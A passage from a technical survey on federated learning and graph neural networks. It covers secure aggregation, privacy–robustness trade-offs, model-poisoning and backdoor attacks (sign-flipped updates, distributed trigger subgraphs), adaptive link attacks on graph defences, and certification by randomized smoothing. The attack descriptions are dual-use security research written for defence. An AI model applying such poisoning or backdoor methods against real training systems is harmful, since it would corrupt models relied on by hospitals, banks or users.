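The masks are random whole numbers, and every sum wraps around at $R$. With $R=100$, client C would send 99, and the total of 110 would wrap around to 10. A masked number is equally likely to take any value, so the server can't infer anything about the update from that number alone. Since an update can contain millions of numbers, each pair of clients agrees only on a short seed, from which both generate the same list of masks.

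When a client drops out, its masks no longer cancel. If C's message never arrives, the server gets 5 + 6 = 11 instead of 2 + 3 = 5. So before sending its update, every client splits its secrets into shares and distributes them among the other clients. A large enough group can rebuild a secret from its shares, while a smaller group learns nothing about it. The server collects shares from the remaining clients, rebuilds C's masks and removes them.

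This repair could expose C's update if C were slow rather than gone. Its message, −1, might arrive after the server had rebuilt the masks, and the server could then add back 2 and 4 to get the update, 5. Each client therefore adds its own second mask and splits that into shares too. For any one client, the others release shares of the pairwise masks if it has dropped out, or of its second mask if its message has arrived, but never both. Rebuilding a secret takes shares from more than half of the clients, or from two thirds if the server may lie about who has dropped out. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) restricts such lies further with signed messages and proofs, but it still assumes that clients register their keys honestly.

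Under the protocol, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masks when there are 1,024 clients and each update contains about a million 16-bit numbers.

The sum can still leak information, as the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues showed. Even without such an attack, the server of a keyboard model can learn that at least one person in the group typed a particular word, though not who.

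### Why a sum is not enough for robust rules

The previous section's five clients sent 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and −50, which add up to −46. Five clients that each send −9.2 produce the same total. The median and Krum both return 1.0 in the first case and −9.2 in the second, so neither rule can be computed from the total alone. Secure aggregation also hides the attacker's update, because a masked −50 looks like any other masked number.

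### Proofs that an update is short

One solution leaves the updates hidden and makes each client prove that its update is no longer than a set limit. The proof is zero-knowledge, meaning that it reveals nothing else. Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, built such a system for a single server. Each client encrypts its update $x_i$ with a short secret key $s_i$:

$$c_i=As_i+e_i+\Delta x_i .$$

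Here $A$ is a random matrix, $e_i$ is a small random error, and $\Delta$ is a scaling factor large enough for rounding to remove the errors later. Adding the encrypted updates gives

$$\sum_i c_i=A\sum_i s_i+\sum_i e_i+\Delta\sum_i x_i .$$

The server can recover the sum of the updates once it knows the sum of the keys, which it gets from a second secure aggregation run with the help of a small committee of clients. This step is comparatively light because the keys are much shorter than the updates. Each client's work is mostly simple linear calculations, so proving that the client did them correctly is fairly easy.

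Armadillo needs three rounds of messages per aggregation. ACORN-robust, the best earlier system that could finish despite cheating clients, needs 9 to 13 rounds for 1,000 clients but less computation on each client. Some other systems have to abort when they detect cheating, so one cheating client can block training. Armadillo's privacy guarantee assumes that the server follows the protocol, though it may collude with some clients. The tested settings allow at most 5% of clients to be malicious and at most 5% to drop out.

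Limiting the length of updates gives the server no more protection than norm-bounding. With a limit of 2, the attacker in the example can no longer send −50, but it can still send −2 and lower the average from 1.0 to 0.4. A backdoor update within the limit also passes the check, and norm-bounding did little against targeted attacks in the tests described in the previous section.

### Groups and encrypted computation

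A server can also run secure aggregation separately within small groups and take the median of the group averages. Smaller groups leave a larger share of the averages free of malicious updates, but they hide each client among fewer others. Suppose that 10 of 100 clients are malicious. In random groups of five, about 8 of the 20 groups contain an attacker, so most group averages come only from honest clients, but each client is hidden among only four others. In groups of ten, about 7 of the 10 groups contain an attacker, and the median is no longer safe.

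Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it cannot read, so the server could in principle apply any robust rule to encrypted updates. Adding encrypted numbers is efficient, but comparing them is slow, and the median requires comparisons for every weight. In *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025) consider such calculations impractical for this reason. In *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing*, Martínez-Luaña, Gude-Santos and colleagues (2026) avoid heavy encryption by mixing the data with random noise and having several machines compute on the mixtures. Their method limits how much colluding machines can learn, but it returns approximate results.

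Two servers can do the work more efficiently if they do not collude. A client splits its update into two random parts, for example 2 into 7 and −5, and sends one part to each server. Each server can add up the parts it receives without contacting the other. To multiply two split values, $x=x_1+x_2$ and $y=y_1+y_2$, the servers must exchange protected messages, because the product $xy$ contains the terms $x_1y_2$ and $x_2y_1$, which neither server can compute alone.

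Even with two separate servers, a careless protocol can fail. Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues (2025), in *DSFL*, describe a flaw in an earlier scheme called LSFL. Client $i$ adds noise $r_i$ to its update $w_i$, sending $a_i=w_i+r_i$ to the first server and $b_i=w_i-r_i$ to the second. To help detect outliers, the second server sends the first one the differences $d_i=\tfrac12 b_i-\bar w$, where $\bar w$ is the average update. If client 1 tells the first server its own $b_1$, that server can calculate

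$$\bar w=\tfrac12 b_1-d_1,\qquad b_i=2(d_i+\bar w),\qquad w_i=\tfrac12(a_i+b_i).$$

One dishonest client thus exposes everyone's update. DSFL replaces this exchange with secret sharing and uses groups to score clients. Herath and colleagues report an overhead of 55.9 milliseconds and 1,088 KB per round.

Ma and colleagues object to two-server designs in general. If one company runs both servers, it can rarely guarantee that they are isolated from each other, and using an outside operator adds engineering work and risk. Appointing a second operator may be easier for a consortium of hospitals than for a company that serves phones.

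### A system that filters shortened updates

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning*, present a two-server system called ABBR. It supports rules that accept or reject whole updates, such as Multi-Krum. Most of the cost of running these rules in private comes from the distances between updates. With 32 clients there are 496 pairs, and for a model with 11 million weights each distance takes 11 million private multiplications. ABBR reduces this work by comparing much shorter versions of the updates:

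1. Each client splits its trained model into two random parts and sends one to each server.
2. The servers generate the same random matrix of +1s and −1s. Each server multiplies its parts by this matrix, which shortens them from millions of numbers to a few thousand. This step uses only addition and subtraction, so the servers need not communicate.
3. The servers jointly compute the distances between the shortened models and run the chosen filter.
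4. They estimate the length of each update from its shortened version. If an accepted update is longer than the median, they shrink it to about the length of the shortest one.
5. They add up the accepted models at full size.

The method works because a random projection approximately preserves distances. To keep squared distances within 10% of their true values with high probability, ABBR needs 1,599 numbers per model for 10 clients and 2,332 for 32 clients, however large the model is.

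For a ResNet-18 model with 32 clients and a filter called FLAME, ABBR cut the time for one round of private filtering from 14,840 seconds to about 133, and the data exchanged between the servers from about 17,200 GB to 3.7 GB. With 128 clients, a round needed about 16 minutes and 78 GB of data exchange. The number of client pairs grows with the square of the number of clients, so a Gboard round with 6,500 phones would have about 2,600 times as many pairs as a round with 128. ABBR therefore suits consortia but not large phone services.

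Zhang and colleagues tested its robustness with 20% malicious clients. The attack plants a backdoor by enlarging the malicious updates, while also making them less conspicuous. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for four filters.

| Filter | Accuracy without attackers: original | ABBR | Backdoor success: original | ABBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 78.2% | 78.0% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| FoolsGold | 80.6% | 80.3% | 92.0% | 2.7% |
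| FABA | 77.6% | 77.2% | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| FLAME | 77.9% | 75.4% | 2.1% | 1.9% |

The shortened updates were almost as useful for filtering as the full ones. FoolsGold improved greatly because ABBR clipped the malicious models after filtering, since both versions of FoolsGold accepted them. Two adaptive attacks, by attackers who knew the rules and all the honest models, reduced an undefended model to 10% accuracy, but ABBR with FLAME stayed above 81%. These attacks aimed to lower general accuracy, so they do not show how ABBR would handle an adaptive backdoor.

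Zhang and colleagues ran the robustness tests without the cryptography, arguing that it would not affect the results. ABBR also relies on the attacker not knowing the random matrix in advance. The matrix reduces millions of numbers to a few thousand, so it maps many different changes to zero. A client that learned the matrix early, perhaps from a dishonest server, could make a large change that neither the filter nor the length check would detect. Median-type rules do not work with ABBR, because the projection mixes the separate weights.

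### Why privacy noise helps attackers

Clients who distrust the server can instead add differential-privacy noise before they send their updates. The server can then read the noisy updates and run any robust rule on them. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, showed why this obvious combination works badly. The classical proofs for rules such as Krum require the honest updates to vary little compared with the length of the true gradient $g$. With noise of standard deviation $s$ on each of $d$ weights, the condition becomes

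$$\frac{\sqrt{V+d\,s^2}}{\lVert g\rVert}\le k(n,f),$$

where $V$ is the ordinary variance of the honest gradients and $k(n,f)$ depends on the rule, the number of clients $n$ and the number of attackers $f$. The total length of the noise is about $s\sqrt d$. Noise of 0.01 per weight has a length of about 0.08 in a model with 69 weights, but about 51 in ResNet-50, which has 25.6 million. Clipping keeps the gradient itself short, so the noise can easily drown it. Averaging many clients cancels much of the noise, but a rule that compares individual updates has to cope with all of it, and attackers can hide within it.

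A larger batch reduces the noise, because each example then has less influence on the average gradient. To satisfy the condition, the batch must grow with $\sqrt d$, which means more than 5,000 examples per client for ResNet-50.

Guerraoui and colleagues also ran tests on the 69-weight model, which detects phishing sites. Five of the 11 clients were malicious, and the server averaged the most tightly clustered updates. With batches of 50, the model tolerated the noise or the attacks alone, but the two together clearly slowed training. With batches of 500, it tolerated both together, although batches of 10 were enough without noise or attacks.

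*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) simulated fraud and clinical-risk prediction with 20 clients, five of them malicious, and found the same pattern. Combining a trimmed mean with client-level privacy gave much better results than privacy alone, but the advantage shrank as the noise increased.

### The limit on privacy, robustness and accuracy

The condition that Guerraoui and colleagues used is sufficient for robustness but not necessary, so their result was too pessimistic. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, found the actual limit for a curious server. If each of $n$ clients holds $m$ records and protects each record with differential privacy, the training error of any algorithm that tolerates $f$ attackers is at least of the order of

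$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2nm^2}+\frac fn\cdot\frac1{\varepsilon^2m^2}+\frac fn\,G^2 ,$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of privacy alone. The last is the cost of robustness when honest clients differ by $G$, which the previous section derived. The middle term is the extra cost of having both.

In large models the extra error can be small, because the first term is $d/f$ times the middle one. With a million weights and ten attackers, it is 100,000 times larger. But this requires a suitable aggregation rule. For the median, the proven error bound has an additional factor of $d$ in the middle term, which makes that term $f$ times as large as the first. Allouah's group reached the limit for strongly convex losses with a rule that searches for the $n-f$ updates whose spread is smallest in their most variable direction. With 100 updates and 10 suspected attackers, an exhaustive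 search would cover about 17 trillion subsets.

The 2025 paper on untrusted participants replaced this search with a fast filter, which repeatedly finds the direction in which the updates vary most and reduces the weight of those furthest out in that direction. In its algorithm, CafCor, each pair of clients also adds noise terms that cancel, as in secure aggregation, but the noise is small enough for the server to filter the individual updates. The privacy part of the error is proportional to $(f+1)d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$, compared with $d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ for a trusted server and $d/(n\varepsilon^2)$ for independent noise from each client. With 100 clients and five attackers, this part of the error is 6 times as large as with a trusted server, compared with 100 times for independent noise.

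In tests with these numbers, CafCor reached 83% accuracy on handwritten digits, the same as training with a trusted server and no attackers. With independent noise, accuracy was around 30% or less. If the malicious clients also told the server their shared noise, CafCor's accuracy fell by 8 percentage points. However, the privacy guarantee was weak, with an $\varepsilon$ of 27.8 for a whole client, which allows the odds to shift by a factor of more than a trillion.

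Trusting the server removes most, but not all, of the conflict. The server can aggregate the true updates and add noise only to the result, as Google does with averages. But this noise has to match the sensitivity of the aggregation rule, and some robust rules are more sensitive than an average. For the values 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, changing one 0 to 10 moves the mean from 4 to 6 but the median from 0 to 10.

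Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, reduce this sensitivity by mixing each client's message with the previous noisy result before aggregation. If the previous result makes up 90% of the mixture, a client controls only the remaining tenth of its own input. They also proved that, with a trusted server and protection for whole clients, the squared length of the remaining gradient is at least of the order of

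$$\frac fn\,G^2+\left(1+\frac fn\right)\frac{d\,G^2\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(n-f)^2}.$$

Since $f$ is less than half of $n$, the factor $1+f/n$ stays below 1.5. Apart from reducing the number of honest clients, attackers therefore add little to the error caused by privacy. For strongly convex losses, the algorithm by Xiang and colleagues matches this limit up to constant factors.

### A client that poisons and spies

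These results treat poisoning and spying as separate problems. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied a single client that does both in *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*. The client computes the combined update from two successive versions of the shared model and applies gradient inversion to it. It uses a pretrained image generator to limit the search to plausible images, and tries several guesses about the server's aggregation rule. It then sends a harmful update, such as its own gradient with the sign reversed. This slows training and so prolongs the early stage, when gradient inversion often works best.

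Ten clients trained small networks on pictures of digits and clothes. Reversing the sign lowered the final accuracy on digits from 81.4% to 48.1% and made the reconstructions closer to the private images than those made by a client that only listened.

Some defences made the reconstruction attack easier. Robust rules such as Krum discard honest updates, so fewer clients' data are mixed together, and they can also slow training. These rules reduced the attacker's reconstruction error even when the attacking client only observed. Adding noise on the clients also reduced the error during the first 20 rounds, apparently because it slowed training, although strong noise hindered the attacker later. In the worst combinations, a defence made the reconstructed images 10 to 15% better than with no defence. But when a rule stopped the poisoning effectively, as the median did for pictures of clothes,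 it also made reconstruction harder.

This is good evidence that the two threats interact, but weaker evidence that the attacker can recover particular private images. In each round, the nine honest clients could contribute up to 4,500 images, and their five local training steps make exact reconstruction harder. A generator that favours plausible images may also lower the average error by drawing typical digits. That could help explain why more noise sometimes appeared to increase leakage even though it strengthened the formal privacy guarantee. The guarantee reached an $\varepsilon$ of 1.2 at the highest noise level, and poisoning does not weaken it. Secure aggregation does not protect against this attack because the attacker needs only the shared model.

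## Edge attacks and the testing of graph defences

A malicious client has to take part in training to attack a federated model, but an attacker may only need to add a link to mislead a graph neural network. *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of credit card fraudsters who transact with a few high-credit users to disguise themselves from a detector that works on the transaction graph.

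Researchers have proposed dozens of defences against such attacks. Most did well in their designers' tests, in which the attacker did not know about the defence, but many failed against attackers who knew about it.

### How one link changes a prediction

Suppose a model sorts papers into biology and computing. Each paper has a single feature, which is positive if its vocabulary is mostly biological and negative if it is mostly about computing. The model averages a paper's number with those of its neighbours and predicts biology if the result is positive. One paper has the number −0.4 and two neighbours with 1.0 and 0.3, so its average is

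$$\frac{-0.4+1.0+0.3}{3}=0.3 .$$

| Change to the graph | New average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | Biology |
| Delete the link to the neighbour with 1.0 | −0.05 | Computing |
| Add a link to a paper with −1.5 | −0.15 | Computing |

Either change reverses the prediction without changing the paper's text. A paper with many links is harder to attack. If it had 20 neighbours with an average of 0.65, its own average would be 0.6, and one fake link to a paper with −1.5 would lower that only to about 0.5, so the attacker would need nine such links to reverse the prediction.

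Real graph networks stack several layers, so an attacker can also target a node by changing its neighbours' links. In *GNNGuard*, Zhang and Zitnik (2020) tested both direct and indirect changes on the Cora citation network with the Nettack attack. One type of graph network had 83.1% accuracy without an attack. Its accuracy on the targeted papers was 27.0% when the attacker changed the targets' own links and 52.5% when the attacker changed only their neighbours' links.

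In one example, Nettack targeted a paper on a peer-to-peer network architecture in a citation graph with 40 topics. The paper's four citation links were all to papers on its own topic, internet technology. Nettack added four fake links to papers on artificial intelligence. After training on the altered graph, the graph neural network assigned the paper to artificial intelligence.

### Why image defences do not fit

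A defender of an image model can limit how much each pixel may change, but a link in a graph is either present or absent, so it cannot change by a small amount. Attackers get around this by treating every possible link as a number between 0 and 1, following the gradient as they would for an image, and then rounding or sampling to get whole links. The search space is large, as the papers in Cora could have about 3.7 million links, and only about 0.15% of them exist.

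It is also unclear which changes count as small. People can check whether an altered photograph still shows a cat, but they can rarely judge an altered graph by eye. Researchers therefore set a budget of changes, either as a share of all links in the graph or relative to the targeted node's degree (its number of links). A budget for the whole graph can be far too large. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that 5% of the links in Cora-ML, a related citation network, amounts to 798 changes, while most nodes have fewer than three links. An attacker with that budget can completely replace the surroundings of many nodes.

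Changing one link affects every node within reach of it, so a defender cannot treat the nodes as separate inputs. In many standard tests, the training graph already includes the nodes that the model must classify, though not their labels, which makes some defences look much better than they are.

### Removing suspicious links

Most early attacks added links between nodes with different features, because these do the most damage. Zhang and Zitnik designed GNNGuard to find such links and weaken or remove them. It assumes that linked nodes usually resemble each other, a property called homophily. In each layer of the network it works as follows:

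1. It measures the similarity between a node and each neighbour by the cosine of the angle between their representations.
2. It turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1, including a fixed share for the node itself.
3. It removes a link if a learned function of the link's weights, seen from both ends, falls below a threshold.
4. It mixes the new weights with those from the previous layer, so that the graph does not change too abruptly.

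Suppose each paper's features list ten words. Two real neighbours each share six words with the target, a cosine similarity of 0.6, and a fake neighbour shares one, a similarity of 0.1. If the target's own features get a weight of 0.25 and the neighbours split the rest in proportion to similarity, each real neighbour gets about 0.35 and the fake one about 0.06. With equal weights, each would get 0.25.

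Under Nettack's direct attack on Cora, a graph convolutional network (GCN) classified 25.0% of the targets correctly without a defence and 70.5% with GNNGuard. GNNGuard restored the correct topic for the peer-to-peer paper in the example.

Pro-GNN, the method by Jin and colleagues, learns a new graph while it trains the network. If $A$ is the matrix of given links and $S$ the matrix of learned ones, it minimises

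$$\lVert A-S\rVert_F^2+\alpha\lVert S\rVert_1+\beta\lVert S\rVert_*+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\left\lVert\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\rVert^2+\mu\,\mathcal L(\theta,S).$$

The first term keeps the new graph close to the old one, and the second favours few links. The third is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and reducing it favours a graph that a few simple patterns can describe. Real networks are often like this because their members form communities, and a fake link between two communities does not fit these patterns. The fourth term penalises links between nodes with different features $x$, and the last is the ordinary training loss.

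Training starts with $S=A$. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts $S$ to reduce these terms, limits its entries to between 0 and 1, and then trains the network's weights $\theta$ on the current graph. Jin and colleagues tested Pro-GNN with Metattack, which tries to lower accuracy on the whole graph. When Metattack changed 25% of Cora's links before training, an ordinary GCN reached 47.5% accuracy and Pro-GNN reached 69.7%. The GCN reached 62.1% without any links, so ignoring the attacked graph was better than using it undefended.

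### Averaging that ignores distant neighbours

Other defences keep the graph but replace the average over neighbours, several of them with median-like rules. An average minimises the sum of squared distances to the neighbours, so a fake neighbour pulls harder the further away it is. Median-like rules minimise the sum of unsquared distances, so each fake neighbour has the same limited pull, but the pulls still add up. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, blame this accumulated error for the failure of such rules against larger attacks.

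Their method, RUNG, removes the pull of any neighbour beyond a threshold $\gamma$. If $y_{ij}$ is the distance between the representations of two linked nodes, after an adjustment for their degrees, the link gets the weight

$$w_{ij}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{y_{ij}}-\frac1\gamma\right).$$

With $\gamma=2$, a neighbour at distance 0.5 has a weight of 1.5, one at distance 1 has a weight of 0.5, and any at distance 2 or more has a weight of 0. RUNG recalculates the weights in each of its ten layers and always mixes in the node's own starting representation. An attacker can still add fake neighbours within the threshold, but these resemble the target and do less harm.

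### Adversarial training and its pitfalls

Adversarial training carries over to graphs with one change to the formula. The attacker chooses a single altered graph $\tilde G$ from the permitted set $\mathcal B(G)$, and this graph affects the loss on every labelled node:

$$\min_\theta\max_{\tilde G\in\mathcal B(G)}\sum_i \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde G)_i,\,y_i\big).$$

Gosch and colleagues found that earlier successes with this method were largely due to how it was tested. When the test nodes are already in the training graph, a defender can store the clean graph and use it in place of whatever the attacker supplies later. The model is then perfectly robust to changes made after training, even though it has not learned to resist attacks.

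The earlier experiments came close to this through self-training, in which a first model predicts labels for the unlabelled nodes and a second model trains on both these predictions and the real labels. The first model made these predictions on the clean graph and included the test nodes, so the second model could memorise the predictions. Gosch and colleagues tested self-training and adversarial training separately. They found that most of the gain came from self-training, and that adversarial training alone sometimes reduced robustness.

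They then kept the test nodes out of the training graph. They also used a model that learned how much weight to give a node's own features and its neighbours at each distance, which a GCN fixes in advance. Besides the limit for the whole graph, they limited the attacker at each node to changing about half as many links as the node had. Without the limit per node, a model trained on a small social network became robust by learning to ignore almost all the links, which defeated the purpose of using a graph.

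On the Citeseer citation network, the adversarially trained model had 73.7% accuracy without an attack and 70.1% when an attacker who knew the model changed 25% of the links. An ordinary GCN fell from 72.0% to 45.3%. Without the limit on link changes per node, the attacker reduced the adversarially trained model's accuracy to 60.9%, so the protection depends partly on whether real attackers face a similar limit.

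### Attacks designed for the defence

A 2022 paper by Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, was the turning point in testing graph defences. They collected 49 published defences and sorted them by whether they improve the graph, the training or the network's architecture. They then divided these groups further and chose seven defences to cover the range, including GNNGuard and Pro-GNN, usually taking the most cited of each kind. They chose them before running any experiments and reported every result, so they did not pick easy targets. They left out adversarial training.

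Almost all the original papers had computed their attacks on an undefended network, often a simplified GCN, and then tested the defence on the altered graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence. They first looked for obvious weaknesses, for example by trying every possible change of one link. Next they computed gradients through the defended model, replacing any part that blocked them with a smoother one. They also changed the attacker's loss so that the attack did not spend changes on nodes the model already got wrong. Finally, they tested the altered graph on the unmodified defence.

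Jaccard-GCN removes links between papers whose word lists overlap too little. An attacker can restrict the search to links that pass this filter, and a first working attack took about half an hour to develop. Developing an attack on SVD-GCN, which replaces the graph with a simpler approximation, took three days. The approximation step made the gradients unstable, so the researchers estimated how much of each new link would remain after that step and used this estimate to guide the search. On Cora-ML, changing 2% of the links reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%.

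Deleting links was unusually effective against GNNGuard. This fits its design, since it can weaken or remove a link but cannot restore a missing one.

The adaptive attacks reduced measured robustness by 40% on average, compared with attacks that ignored the defence. Almost half of the defences did worse than an ordinary GCN, and most of the others were about as robust as one. GRAND, which trains on randomly altered features, and Soft-Median, which uses a median-like average, kept some advantage in some settings. GRAND did better on Citeseer than on Cora-ML. Both defences' gains were smaller than their designers had reported. Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned every defence for the most robustness possible without losing accuracy, so poor tuning does not explain the results.

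Hou and colleagues later attacked a larger set of models in a similar way. The table shows the share of targeted Cora-ML papers that each model still classified correctly. The attacker's budget is a percentage of the number of links the target paper has, so at 100% the attacker can change four links for a paper that has four.

| Model | No attack | 20% | 100% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that ignores links | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
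| GCN | 82.7% | 40.7% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| Pro-GNN | 84.7% | 47.3% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| GNNGuard | 82.7% | 44.0% | 14.0% | 2.0% |
| Soft-Median | 80.0% | 72.7% | 46.7% | 8.7% |
| RUNG | 84.0% | 75.3% | 70.7% | 69.3% |

The first row is the relevant baseline because a defender who fears attacks on the links can always discard the links. GNNGuard and Pro-GNN fall far below this baseline even at the smallest attack budget. RUNG is about 11 points above it when there is no attack and only about 3 points below it in the worst case. That is a good trade-off if attacks are rare, but Hou and colleagues designed both RUNG and the attacks on it, and a stronger attack might lower RUNG's figures.

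### A large benchmark with less informed attackers

Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) judged GNNGuard much more favourably in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*. They compared seven attacks on six graphs, using more than 453,000 training runs. The attackers knew the graph and its labels but not the network or defence, so they planned their changes on a substitute model.

The researchers tuned each defended and undefended model on clean data, as a developer would. They then attacked 50 nodes that the model had classified correctly, including some with very many links and some with very few. Earlier studies had usually chosen targets by the model's confidence or at random.

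The table shows how often changing one link caused an error on the three graphs where linked nodes tend to be similar, averaged over the seven attacks. Evasion attacks change the graph after training, and poisoning attacks change it before training.

| Graph | GCN, evasion | GNNGuard, evasion | GCN, poisoning | GNNGuard, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 26.7% | 7.4% | 29.4% | 8.2% |
| Citeseer | 25.4% | 3.9% | 29.9% | 4.5% |
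| Pubmed | 30.6% | 3.8% | 30.3% | 5.1% |
| All three | 27.6% | 5.0% | 29.9% | 5.9% |

GNNGuard was the best defence on these graphs, and GRAND was consistently second. Defences helped less when the attacker could change more links. The defences lowered Nettack's success rate from 49.1% to 32.2% in evasion attacks and from 53.6% to 23.6% in poisoning attacks, averaged over budgets of one to five links.

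One of the seven attacks was a deliberately simple baseline that chooses which links to change from the nodes' degrees and features, without gradients or a substitute model. On the three graphs, it was the weakest attack on average against undefended networks, but the strongest against defended ones in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. This led Ngo and colleagues to doubt how much the sophisticated attacks had gained. It also suggests that an attack optimised against an undefended model loses most of its effectiveness once a defence is in place. Mujkanovic and colleagues had criticised the use of such attacks to test defences.

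Nodes with many links resisted attack even without a defence, with misclassification rates between 5 and 28% depending on the attack and the network. Studies that rarely target such nodes therefore exaggerate the danger for large networks, where nodes often have many more links than in Cora. However, this advantage depends on limiting the attacker to a fixed number of changes. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the number of changes needed usually grows in proportion to a node's degree, so an attacker who can add many fake links can still succeed.

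The benchmark also gave GNNGuard a misleading perfect score on Chameleon, a graph whose linked nodes tend to differ. GNNGuard removed every link, so no attack on the links could change a prediction, and the misclassification rate was 0% throughout. This measure counts only changed predictions, so it gives the same perfect score to a successful defence and to a model that ignores the graph, as this one did. Zhang and Zitnik had suggested comparing nodes' structural roles instead of their features on such graphs, but they tested the idea on artificial graphs.

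RUNG was the best defence on Chameleon and on Squirrel, a similar graph. When one link was changed after training, most attacks caused an error rate of about 2% or less against RUNG, compared with up to 70% against an undefended GCN. Poisoning still succeeded against RUNG in roughly 6 to 21% of cases.

The two studies of GNNGuard are compatible because they assume different attackers. Ngo and colleagues excluded fully adaptive attacks that target a defence's core mechanism, arguing that real attackers and defenders rarely know each other's methods. They ran one attack directly on the defended models, and it performed about as well as when they planned it on a substitute model. But Mujkanovic and colleagues had warned that applying a standard attack directly to a defence may be too weak a test, because the attacker also has to get around filters and unstable gradients.

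GNNGuard offers useful protection against an outsider who can change one or two links and knows nothing about the defence, but little against someone who knows or guesses that the system discards dissimilar neighbours. A fraudster may well guess this, since fraudsters already try to look ordinary to their neighbours. The size of the attack also matters, and Mujkanovic's group let the attacker change up to twice as many links as the target had. A firm guarantee of protection would require a certificate.

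The same weakness affects newer systems that reuse a pretrained graph model. To adapt the model to a new task, developers keep its weights fixed and learn a "prompt", which can be a small vector added to the nodes' features. In *GPromptShield*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) found that existing prompts lost much of their accuracy when Metattack changed 20% of the links in the new task's graph. Their defence learns separate prompts for nodes with few links, nodes unlike their neighbours and nodes at the ends of suspicious links. They report that it improves accuracy under both adaptive and non-adaptive attacks.

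### Backdoors in federated graph models

Drug companies or banks may want to train a graph network together without sharing their molecules or transactions. A malicious participant can then mount a graph attack through the local data and training it controls. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied backdoors in this setting in *More is Better (Mostly)*, using models that classify whole graphs, such as molecules. The attacker inserts a small random subgraph, the trigger, into some training graphs and labels them with the class the backdoor should produce.

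The study compared two versions of the attack. In the centralised version, one client trains with a large trigger made up of several smaller ones. In the distributed version, several malicious clients each use one of the smaller triggers, and the server's averaging combines what their models have learned. Most tests had five clients, two or three of them malicious in the distributed version. Tests on artificial graphs had up to 100 clients. The distributed attack was more successful in almost all cases.

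The backdoors also generalised more than those in image models. After a centralised attack, each small trigger worked about as well as the large one it was part of, although no client had trained on the small triggers separately.

Xu and colleagues tested one federated defence, FoolsGold, which reduces the influence of clients that send suspiciously similar updates. Both attacks evaded it. A graph has no fixed positions, and they argue that different subgraphs push the model in different directions. Malicious updates may resemble one another when the data are images, because the parts of a distributed trigger then occupy fixed positions.

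The centralised attack has only one malicious client, so FoolsGold has no similar malicious updates to detect and may instead penalise honest clients that resemble each other. This would explain why the attack became more successful under FoolsGold while the model's ordinary accuracy fell.

The failure of FoolsGold is weak evidence of how robust aggregation by medians or Krum would perform. Xu and colleagues avoided enlarging the malicious updates because such rules can detect enlarged updates. But these rules need an honest majority, and in some of the tests three of the five clients were malicious.

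*Bkd-FedGNN* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2023) provides a benchmark that extends backdoor attacks from whole graphs to single nodes, the relevant case for classifying accounts in a payment network. *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (2024) notes that adaptive attacks had broken the empirical backdoor defences for other kinds of data, and proposes a defence with a certified guarantee against distributed triggers.

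## Certificates for graphs by random edge flips

Adaptive attacks defeated GNNGuard and most of the other graph defences tested, and those that survived may fail against the next attack. Certificates avoid this problem for attacks up to a stated size. Randomized smoothing, one way to obtain certificates, extends fairly directly from images to graphs because it uses only a model's outputs and works for any network.

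### A vote over noisy images

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) applied the method to images. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of each copy, and labels each copy with an ordinary classifier. The most common label is the prediction.

If an attacker alters the image slightly, noisy copies of the altered image still look much like noisy copies of the original, so most of the votes cannot change. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains, the resulting bound depends only on the share of votes and the size of the alteration. Suppose that a share $p$ of the original's copies receive the winning label and that the attacker moves the image by a distance $r$. The label then keeps a share of at least

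$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac r\sigma\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. This share stays above one half as long as $r$ is smaller than $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the safe radius. With $\sigma=0.5$ and a 95% majority, $R$ is about 0.82.

Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, meaning that the model classified 49% of the test images correctly and provably kept those labels under any change smaller than that radius. On a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 lets the attacker change one value by half its range. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each value can move by only about a third of one of the 255 brightness steps.

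The defender estimates $p$ from a finite number of copies, so the calculation uses a cautious lower limit on $p$ and leaves a small chance of error. According to *RRISE* (2026), Cohen's method used up to 100,000 copies per image and took more than 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 ImageNet images, or nearly two minutes per image. *RRISE* instead trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote.

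### Flipping links

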